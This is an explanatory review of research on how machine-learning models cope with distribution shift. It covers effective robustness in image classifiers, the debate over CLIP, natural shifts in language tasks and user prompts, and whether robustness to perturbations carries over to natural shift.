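In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines well beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 models. Among classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. On satellite photographs from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, the line accounted for 98% of the variation. Earlier theory did not imply this pattern, because it limited the gap between the two accuracies but allowed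 any value within that limit.

### Why there might be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and move the centres a distance $\eta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting these into the formula gives

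$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\eta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term gives a straight line on a scale very similar to the logit. The second depends on how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last fraction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, classifiers with 80% and 90% accuracy fall to about 72% and 82% under the shift, regardless of how they were trained.

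The argument requires the classifier to be independent of the shift. An adversary who knows the weights can choose $\Delta$ to harm one classifier more than another, which makes the line disappear. Pretraining data can also contain information about $\Delta$, in which case a model may lie above the line.

### Where the trend fails

Miller and colleagues found no useful line for Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Without a line, $\beta$ can't be sensibly defined, and a model that appears to have 20 points of effective robustness may just have had a lucky random start.

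Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. Based on the simple model, this may be because real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise was equal in all of them. With noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

On photographs from wildlife cameras, the models fell along two lines, one for those pretrained on ImageNet and one for those trained from scratch. The paper counts this among its precise trends, but $R^2$ was only 0.54 for the models trained from scratch.

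When models' accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet, the line bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network whose mistakes were used to select the ImageNet-A images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in text. On SWAG, a test of commonsense inference filtered in this way, the best model scored 59% at release, and BERT scored 86% two months later.

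Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher accuracy on shifted data required giving up some standard accuracy. In such cases, developers who follow the common practice of keeping only the models with the best standard accuracy would discard the models that are most accurate on shifted data, and would never notice the trade-off.

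### The dispute over CLIP

The largest apparent exception to the trend was CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. It can classify a picture "zero-shot", with no labelled examples of the task, by computing which of several written category names fits best. Across the seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy.

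The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on only one shifted test, ImageNetV2, which was built in much the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points.

#### Is it the language or the images?

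Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether learning from language made CLIP robust. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with category labels. Both models followed roughly the same line. They also took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection and replaced the captions with category labels by simple word matching. Training on these labelled photographs without a language model gave results similar to CLIP's method. Fang and colleagues concluded that more diverse training images made CLIP robust, and that language helped only by making it possible to use such images without labelling them.

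*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds a larger role for language. Models trained on images with text took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images, ahead of other models with similarly large training sets. But this ranking uses raw accuracy, and the models also learned from different images. The experiments by Fang and colleagues are better evidence of language's effect because they kept the training images the same.

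#### Which test is in-distribution?

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned the measurement because standard accuracy in all this work meant accuracy on ImageNet, which CLIP was not trained on.

Suppose model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on photographs from YFCC. Model B, trained on YFCC, scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the YFCC photographs. Both score 55% on a shifted test. B looks more robust if ImageNet is the standard test, because it reaches the same shifted accuracy from a lower start, and A looks more robust if YFCC is the standard test. Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models tested on ImageNetV2, where whichever models had not trained on data like the standard test appeared more robust.

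Their remedy is to use both tests and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two in-distribution accuracies. If the two weights are equal, A and B get the same prediction and the same effective robustness. The table gives average effective robustness in points over four shifted tests. LAION is another collection of captioned web images, and the ImageNet models are those from the comparison with LAION.

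| Training data | ImageNet as the only standard test | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also fitted better, with $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98 for the models involving LAION. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP-type models have no effective robustness gain over standard classifiers.

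One reason for caution is that the LAION models were used to fit the plane. Accuracy on the LAION test also largely indicates whether a model trained on LAION, so this second variable can absorb any advantage from that training. Models that were not used in the fit provide a fairer check. For LAION models from the OpenCLIP project, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Some fine-tuned models kept an average of 4.7 points, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about them.

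Some papers still measure robustness to shifts from ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes most zero-shot CLIP models as clearly more robust to these shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds positive effective robustness on all the natural shifts and positive relative robustness on all but ImageNetV2.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. A CLIP model handles sketches better than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, which is useful to know when choosing between them. Shi and colleagues show that CLIP's accuracy on data like its own training set largely predicts this advantage, so there is little sign of a further ability to cope with unfamiliar images. Both findings fit the view of Fang and colleagues that the advantage comes from the training data.

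### Why the metric is hard to apply to language models

Surveys of language-model robustness mostly use simpler definitions and measures. Zhang and colleagues describe out-of-distribution robustness as dealing with "unexpected real-world application scenarios", which does not mention a training distribution. Kumar and Mishra list measures including accuracy on out-of-distribution data and the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, neither of which removes the effect of plain accuracy.

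A tester has to choose an in-distribution test before calculating effective robustness. If one language model was trained on many shopping sites and another on many travel forums, the first may look more robust when the in-distribution test uses hotel reviews and the second when it uses kettle reviews, as with models A and B. The plane could correct for this only if the tester knew what each model was trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply to models with private training data, which rules out most commercial language models.

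Test items that leak into the training data distort effective robustness in either direction. An ordinary model might score 80% on the standard test and 68.7% on the shifted one. If leaked standard items raised its standard score to 85%, the invented line from earlier would predict 75.7% on the shifted test. Its effective robustness would drop from zero to −7 points, although it handles the shift as well as before. If the shifted items had leaked instead, the model would look more robust than it is.

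CLIP's developers had the training images, so they could check for overlap with the test images. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of test images had near-duplicates in the training data, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They could not verify that their detector found every duplicate among 400 million images.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports one test that was truly unfamiliar to CLIP, the handwritten digits of MNIST. A search of the training data turned up almost no similar images, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 88%, worse than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. The paper concludes that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead relies on training data so varied that everything will be "effectively in-distribution". Language models trained on much of the web may also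 rely on similarly varied data, but outsiders usually cannot search that data to check.

Baseline language models are also scarce. Taori and colleagues had 78 ordinary classifiers trained on the same images, but developers of language models mostly use their own mixtures of data. A leading model may also be more accurate than every available baseline, in which case the line has to be extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it.

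The choice of prompt adds noise to both accuracies. A version of this problem appeared with CLIP, when its developers wrote the category names to suit each dataset and average effective robustness rose by 5 points with no change to the model. That increase is larger than most of the gains that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2.

### Attempts with language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, adapted the approach by replacing accuracy with loss, which for a test question measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They acknowledge that they had no matched pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Instead, they plotted loss on general web text against loss on tasks such as MMLU and ARC.

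Their baseline models were checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points during training. They used more than 6,000, usually 200 to 800 for each configuration. The points followed a curve of the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two datasets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that the model could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

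Changing the pretraining data moved models to a different curve. Changing their size, context length, optimiser settings or even architecture made almost no difference to which curve they followed. Mamba and Llama process text in very different ways, but versions with about 420 million parameters, trained on the same text collection (The Pile), had the same average loss on web text, 3.41, and nearly the same loss on the tasks, 4.70 and 4.68.

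The effect of the data was much larger. Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu (a selection of educational web pages) and the other on C4 (a more general web collection), both had an average loss of 3.58 on web text, but their average losses on the tasks were 4.04 and 4.78, respectively. Most of this difference came from MMLU, where the losses were 2.24 and 5.33. The C4 model did slightly better on two of the other four tasks. FineWeb-Edu may contain more text that resembles exam questions, in which case MMLU is less of a shift for the model trained on it.

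This supports the finding from vision that training data matter most, but it does not measure effective robustness in the original sense, because the web text may not be in-distribution for every model and the tasks may not be out-of-distribution. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The curve fitted Mamba's losses on ARC-Challenge well, even though Mamba's accuracy there never rose above chance.

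Fine-tuning provides a clearer starting point, because the tester knows which examples the model was trained on last. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes language models on one dataset and records accuracy on that task and on several out-of-distribution tests at successive checkpoints. It then removes the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-distribution accuracy predicts, and checks whether the remainders on different tests are correlated. These remainders resemble effective robustness, but they come from comparing stages of one model's training instead of different models. Fine-tuning also doesn't erase what a model learned earlier, and Miller and colleagues had already noted that pretraining on other data changes what "in-distribution" means.

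When a prompted model's training data is unknown, a tester can still plot accuracy on, for example, hotel reviews against accuracy on kettle reviews and look for models above the line. The kettle reviews are then better called a reference test than an in-distribution one. The plot can show that a model does better on hotel reviews than others with the same score on kettle reviews, but it cannot show whether the model copes well with unfamiliar text or has simply trained on more hotel reviews.

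## How do language models perform when data and users shift naturally?

Fine-tuned models usually do worse on text from a new source, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the source. In one set of experiments, question-answering models lost about 1.5 points when the new questions were about other Wikipedia articles and 17.4 points when they were about Amazon reviews. Large general-purpose models seem to cope better, but there is much less evidence on them.

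### Kinds of natural shift

Researchers sort natural shifts in several ways. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) distinguishes changes of medium, time and domain. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* uses two categories, genres and sub-populations, such as groups of writers or products. The 2021 survey by Wang and colleagues adds dialects, speakers and grammatical errors. The table gives examples of the main kinds for a classifier trained on household appliance reviews.

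| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | New appliance reviews, gathered in the same way as the old ones |
| New domain | Hotel reviews |
| Time | Reviews from five years later that complain about the kettle's app |
| Dialect | "This kettle is pure dead brilliant", from a customer in Glasgow |
| New user population | Reviews by hotel managers who each bought fifty kettles |

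Real data often shift in several of these ways at once. The hotel managers may also write later and in another dialect, so a fall in accuracy would not show which change caused it.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

In SQuAD, a model receives a Wikipedia passage and a question, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new SQuAD test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, using the original task instructions and nearly the same procedure for hiring workers. Only the source of the passages differed: other Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

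They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on each set and scored them by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "steel handle" and the model picks "black steel handle", it has both correct words and one extra, which gives an F1 of 0.8. For a human baseline, some of the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set.

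| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia passages as on the Amazon reviews, so the reviews seem to have added little difficulty for them. XLNet, the best model on the original test, matched the human score of 95.1 there but scored 81.7 on the reviews, where people scored 92.1.

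Better models lost fewer points when tested on Amazon reviews. BiDAF, one of the weaker models, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, while a large version of BERT scored 92.7 and 80.8. Across all models, each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 more points on Amazon, and a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation. Years of work on SQuAD had therefore also improved results on Amazon reviews, which nobody was optimising for.

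It is less clear why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder than the newspaper. Miller and colleagues compared the sets by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required. They then calculated how far the scores would have fallen if only the mix of questions had changed. These differences explained only a small part of the drop.

Scores fell much less on new Wikipedia passages than on ImageNetV2. The small drop suggests that developers had not over-tuned their models to the old SQuAD questions. GSM1k is a similar test for mathematics, with newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. A model that does much better on the old problems than on equally hard new ones has probably memorised some of the old ones.

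### Pretraining

Pretraining on general text made models much more robust. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They either trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another, such as reviews of American restaurants and then of Japanese ones, or paired two similar datasets. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored more than 35% lower under shift, while RoBERTa, a pretrained model, scored slightly higher.

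Some shifts had hardly any effect on pretrained models. BERT was trained on transcribed telephone calls to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on other calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure why pretraining helped. RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT and was more robust, but the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the weaker models used GloVe word embeddings, which were trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Larger versions of BERT did not lose less performance under shift than smaller ones, although larger image classifiers did.

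The older models also failed to detect unfamiliar text. The researchers trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on other text, such as posts about motorcycles and space. Classifiers without pretraining were often more confident about these posts than about film reviews, so a developer could not use low confidence to decide which texts a person should check. Pretrained models did better but still did not cleanly separate the two kinds of text.

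### How large are the losses across tasks?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets with the same kinds of labels. Scores fell by an average of 20% of their original value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people who received instructions and a few examples from the original data fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

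ELECTRA-large's performance relative to people varied widely between tasks. After training on short film reviews, it correctly classified the sentiment of 94.7% of reviews on datasets such as Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, slightly more than people did. It did worst at judging whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 37.9 against 59.0 for people. Excluding that task reduces the gap between the model and people in the overall average from 5.5 to 3.3 points.

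Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more for robustness than its size. However, they measure robustness by the relative drop in score, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models anyway.

*GLUE-X* also includes a few test sets that are not entirely natural. One of them, HANS, consists of sentences generated from templates to catch models that rely on word overlap between two sentences. Such challenge sets are often the hardest. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) examined 19 models fine-tuned on nine training sets and found 14 cases where accuracy on the shifted data was close to ordinary accuracy. The tests with accuracy below 44% were challenge sets. A model can therefore do badly on a benchmark labelled "out-of-distribution" and still handle an ordinary change of topic or genre well.

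### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

All of these models were fine-tuned for one task. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) also tested prompted models. It compared more than 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the standard test and 15 other question-answering datasets as shifted tests. Besides the Reddit and Amazon sets, the shifted tests included school science questions, medical articles and film plots.

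Effective robustness was measured against a line fitted to the fully fine-tuned models. Architecture, model size and the use of methods that train only a few parameters made little difference to it. Models used zero-shot or with a few worked examples in the prompt were well above the line, but fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. As the number of training examples for GPT-type models rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved and their effective robustness fell.

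CLIP showed the same pattern in vision, and the same objection applies here, because SQuAD isn't an in-distribution test for a model that never trained on it. In absolute terms, the prompted models had no clear lead on the shifted tests. The best model prompted with worked examples did about as well on them as the best fine-tuned model, which scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

The overall pattern had exceptions. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with search results as passages, most prompted models were less robust than the fine-tuned ones, and only the largest did better.

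Prompted models have a clearer advantage on BOSS, a benchmark from *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It covers five tasks, including sentiment, toxic language and finding names in a text. Kumar and Mishra describe each task as having one large in-distribution dataset and three shifted ones. Large language models given worked examples did better than small fine-tuned models on shifted data but worse on in-distribution data, and both still had difficulties. BOSS isn't purely a test of natural shift, since one of its sentiment datasets contains examples that people wrote to mislead models.

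These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far more capable. It is probably still true that fine-tuning a small model can work very well if new data will resemble the training data, but that its advantage shrinks or disappears if the new data may come from anywhere.

### Real users over time

Researchers selected the tasks in the test sets discussed so far. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied what people ask language models in practice. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between OpenAI models and people who received free access in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and reply from 479,000 conversations classified as English, and divided these exchanges in three ways.

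- For time, they sorted the messages into 12 equal groups between April 2023 and May 2024, which they call months.
- For user groups, they treated each internet address as one user and sorted users by how early they first appeared and how many messages they sent per day. This gave eight usable groups.
- For geography, they used nine cities, states or regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

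Pairing these slices gave 192 settings, each with training data from one slice and test prompts from another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each of 27 training sets to reproduce the OpenAI models' replies, which produced 81 models.

#### How different are two collections of prompts?

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift between training and test prompts instead of assuming it. Their main measure, MAUVE, was designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It turns each text into an embedding, clusters the embeddings, and compares how the two sets of texts are distributed across the clusters.

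Suppose an appliance company's early prompts are 80% complaints and 20% requests for instructions, and its later prompts are 40% and 60%. An equal mixture of the two collections would be 60% and 40%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a collection $P$ is from a mixture $R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{R_k}.$$

The KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two collections is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$ for the early prompts and about 0.08 for the later ones. MAUVE repeats the calculation for mixtures in other proportions and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. Unlike most measures of shift, MAUVE is higher when the collections are more alike.

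A MAUVE score depends on how the text is embedded and clustered. If complaints about kettles and complaints about refunds end up in the same cluster, the score won't reflect a shift from one to the other.

LENS includes three other measures. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift. BLEU counts shared sequences of one to four tokens, so it is sensitive to wording but not to meaning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each token of the new prompts, so it rises when the text is less predictable. It hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples. The reported perplexity values are around 0.01, but the paper's formula cannot give a value below 1, so they are probably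 on some other scale.

#### What the "73% average loss" means

Seegmiller and Preum's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost, not a drop in accuracy. In each setting, they compared a model with an "oracle" model trained on data matching the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

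A model could lose all of these comparisons without giving a wrong answer. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle and both models give correct instructions, GPT-4o may still choose the longer or better-formatted reply. The 73% does not measure how much worse the losing answers were.

The table gives averages for the three base models. The percentages don't quite add up to 100.

| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Losses | Wins | Ties |
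|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Models trained on older prompts had a small disadvantage, winning about 46% of the comparisons that weren't ties, where 50% would mean no disadvantage. Losses tended to increase with the time between the training and test prompts. Early prompts were often casual, such as a request to make up sentences with the word "impartial", while later ones were longer and specified a format. This description probably exaggerates the change, because it comes from a small sample of prompts that the researchers chose for being especially different.

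#### Why did user groups do so much worse?

The shift between user groups was smaller than the shift over time by all three measures in the table, but models did worse than the comparison model about twice as often under the user shift (87% of comparisons, or 88% in parts of the paper) as under the time shift. Some of this gap probably comes from how Seegmiller and Preum chose the comparison model's training data. They describe that choice in an appendix but do not discuss it as a cause.

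In the time settings, the comparison model was trained on a random sample from every month up to and including the test month. If the test prompts come from month 5 and the other model was trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the comparison model's data come from those same three months and only a sixth from the test month. In the user-group settings, the comparison model was trained only on the test group, and the other model only on different groups. The two models were therefore much more similar in the time settings.

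The rival model may also have learned the habits of particular users. Each user belongs to only one group, so the rival trained on other prompts from the same users who wrote the test prompts. Some of these users reused templates. When the researchers read prompts from high-volume users, they saw one template for writing very short messages several times. They had removed exact duplicates, but a model that has trained on many versions of a template still has a large advantage on a new version.

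The geographical results may have the same problem. Both published examples from Pennsylvania that ask for a script are about college sport, and one user could easily have written both. One of the Paris examples is in French, although the dataset was supposed to be in English. Some of the differences between regions may reflect a few prolific users or a faulty language filter.

The loss rates also varied surprisingly little between user-group settings. Their standard deviation was 2 to 4 points, depending on the model, and a test of 100 prompts would produce about 3 points by chance. MAUVE varied widely between the same settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. If the amount of shift had caused the losses, pairs of similar groups should have had clearly lower loss rates.

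Seegmiller and Preum point out that a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California, where MAUVE was relatively high at 0.54, lost 77% of its comparisons instead of the usual 88%. But the time settings had the same average MAUVE and a loss rate of only 44%. Something other than the measured shift must explain much of the difference between 77% and 44%.

The researchers measured MAUVE between random samples of prompts but did not compare models trained on such samples, which would have been a simple control. Without that comparison, the results support the claim that training on a group's own prompts improves performance for that group, but they don't show that new users reduce performance more than the passage of time does.

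### Dialect, edited texts and large general models

LENS provides little evidence about large general-purpose models. Its fine-tuned models had at most 14 billion parameters and trained on no more than 10,000 prompts from one group of users. This is similar to a company fine-tuning a small model on its first customers' questions. A general assistant normally trains on much more varied prompts, so a new group of users is less likely to send prompts unlike those it trained on. The 14B model did no better than the 7B one, but that range is too narrow to predict how much larger models would behave.

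*GLUE-X* found that performance fell by an average of 20% under shift in fine-tuned models with fewer than 800 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Seegmiller and Preum nonetheless cite it as evidence that large language models often lose that much. Results from Awadalla, Yuan and their colleagues suggest that a large prompted model depends less on any one dataset, but neither study followed a deployed model as its users changed.

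Researchers have studied dialect for years, mostly as a question of fairness. The survey of out-of-distribution evaluation describes a 2019 study by Borkan and colleagues in which a toxicity classifier was least accurate on harmless comments associated with Black people. LENS contains only indirect evidence about dialect, because Seegmiller and Preum did not label the dialect of any prompt and so could not separate it from topic. They suggest that dialects explain part of the difference between regions, and cite a 2025 study by Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi on how well language models understand conversations in different dialects.

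Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied reading-comprehension passages that had changed naturally since the versions in the models' pretraining data, and found that performance fell by up to 70%, according to Seegmiller and Preum. Even a very large model can be affected, because it may have memorised an old version of a Wikipedia article and answer from that instead of from the new one. But the 70% drop is the worst case, and an edit can also make a question harder to answer from the passage.

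## Does robustness to perturbations carry over to natural shift?

A script can create a perturbation test by misspelling 10,000 reviews in seconds, while a test of natural shift requires someone to find and label new reviews. If models that withstand typos and paraphrases also performed better on new topics and new users, testers could often skip the test of natural shift. Among image classifiers, robustness to perturbations has been a weak predictor of robustness to natural shift at best. For language models, there is too little direct evidence to tell whether robustness carries over.

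### The case for a link

In their 2021 survey, Wang and colleagues express both kinds of robustness as accuracy on a distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ that differs from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The connection becomes closer if one looks for the worst $\mathcal{D}'$ within a distance $r$ of $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}':\,W(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}')\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\mathcal{D}'}\big[L(f(x'),y')\big].$$

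Here $L$ is the loss, and the distributions within distance $r$ form a ball around $\mathcal{D}$. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, measure $W$ by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one has to move the inputs to turn one distribution into the other. In one version of this distance, no input may move further than $r$. If the labels stay the same, the worst distribution in the ball is then the one in which every input has been replaced by its most damaging variant:

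$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

This is the usual definition of worst-case robustness. In another version, $r$ limits the root mean square of the distances, so 1% of the inputs can move by up to $10r$ if the rest do not move.

Yi and colleagues prove that a model whose loss changes little within a radius of $2r$ around its training examples also does well on every distribution in the ball. The guarantee includes a term for sampling error, however, which is proportional to

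$$\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2s/r^2+1}}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values in an image, $s$ is the largest total difference between two images, and $n$ is the number of training images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so $s$ can be as large as 3,072 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. With $r = 8/255$, the exponent is about 6.2 million, and $n$ would have to be a number with over 23 million digits before this term became small. The theorem gives a reason to expect a link, but it can't guarantee anything about a real classifier.

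A more intuitive argument involves spurious features, which correlate with the correct answer in the training data without determining it. Suppose most appliance reviews that mention a gift are positive, and a classifier has learned to use the word. Someone can fool it by adding "It was a gift" to a complaint. The classifier will also lose accuracy on hotel reviews, where few people mention gifts. Wang and colleagues describe work that attributes both failures to such features. If that is right, training a model to ignore them should help with both.

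But failures under perturbation and under natural shift often have separate causes. A classifier may misclassify "hapy" because of how its tokeniser splits the word, and a hotel review because it never learned that "draughty" is a complaint. Fixing the tokenisation problem would not help it classify the review. Removing spurious features from the training data has also had mixed results. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, filtering out examples with superficial patterns significantly lowers ordinary accuracy and sometimes lowers accuracy on shifted data too.

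### The two balls contain different changes

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance, and which changes are in the ball depends on that choice. If distance is the number of character edits, "kettel" is two edits from "kettle", while a hotel review is dozens of edits from any kettle review. A ball around "Very happy with it" that is large enough to include a hotel review would also include "Very unhappy with it", which is two edits away. A classifier that gave the same answer throughout that ball would be useless because it would label both kettle reviews the same.

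Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't apply to distant distributions, such as the paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, because most of the pixels differ from those of a photograph. They also point out that a model perfectly stable over a large enough region gives almost the same output for every input.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) uses a similar ball in a theory of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It concludes that larger models can tolerate a larger radius around the pretraining distribution. Applying this to hotel reviews would still require knowing whether they lie within that radius.

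The survey of out-of-distribution evaluation compares perturbations and natural shift by whether they change semantic features, which bear on the correct answer, or background features, such as writing style. A typo can make a word like "wonderful" unrecognizable to the model, which removes semantic information, while some paraphrase attacks change only the style. Moving from film reviews to tweets can change both kinds of features and introduce new vocabulary.

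The survey treats both perturbations and natural shifts as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule connecting them to the correct answers does not. Natural shift can change this rule, as with the Amazon customers who give different star ratings for the same words, and robustness to typos does not help with that.

Robustness may not even carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models failed to generalise to new attack patterns. Taori and colleagues mention a study by Belinkov and Bisk that found limited transfer between artificial and naturally occurring one-word substitutions.

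### Evidence from images

Taori and colleagues took the ImageNet classifiers with robustness interventions or extra training data and correlated two measures of their synthetic robustness with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set. The correlation was 0.24 for robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog, which therefore explained about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

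A correlation is hard to find on ImageNetV2 because even the standout models were only one or two points above the line, which leaves little variation to predict. However, the results were similar on the other natural shifts. No single synthetic test was a consistent predictor, although some did better than the average of all of them. For example, robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with robustness to new datasets. But models trained on brightness changes or blur did not have much effective robustness to new datasets.

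The robustness from adversarial training did carry over to tests that score each classifier on its worst frame in a 20-frame stretch of video. The table gives the results in percentage points, and its last row is for ImageNet-R. The relative robustness figures in the first two rows are for ResNet-50 networks.

| Natural test | Models | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
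| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | Adversarially trained, average | 6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | Adversarially trained, average | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | One adversarially trained network | 22.7 | 5.7 |

The gain on video frames makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ in small ways that resemble the changes used in training. But the adversarially trained networks were still less accurate than ordinary networks on the worst frames, clearly on the first test and marginally on the second.

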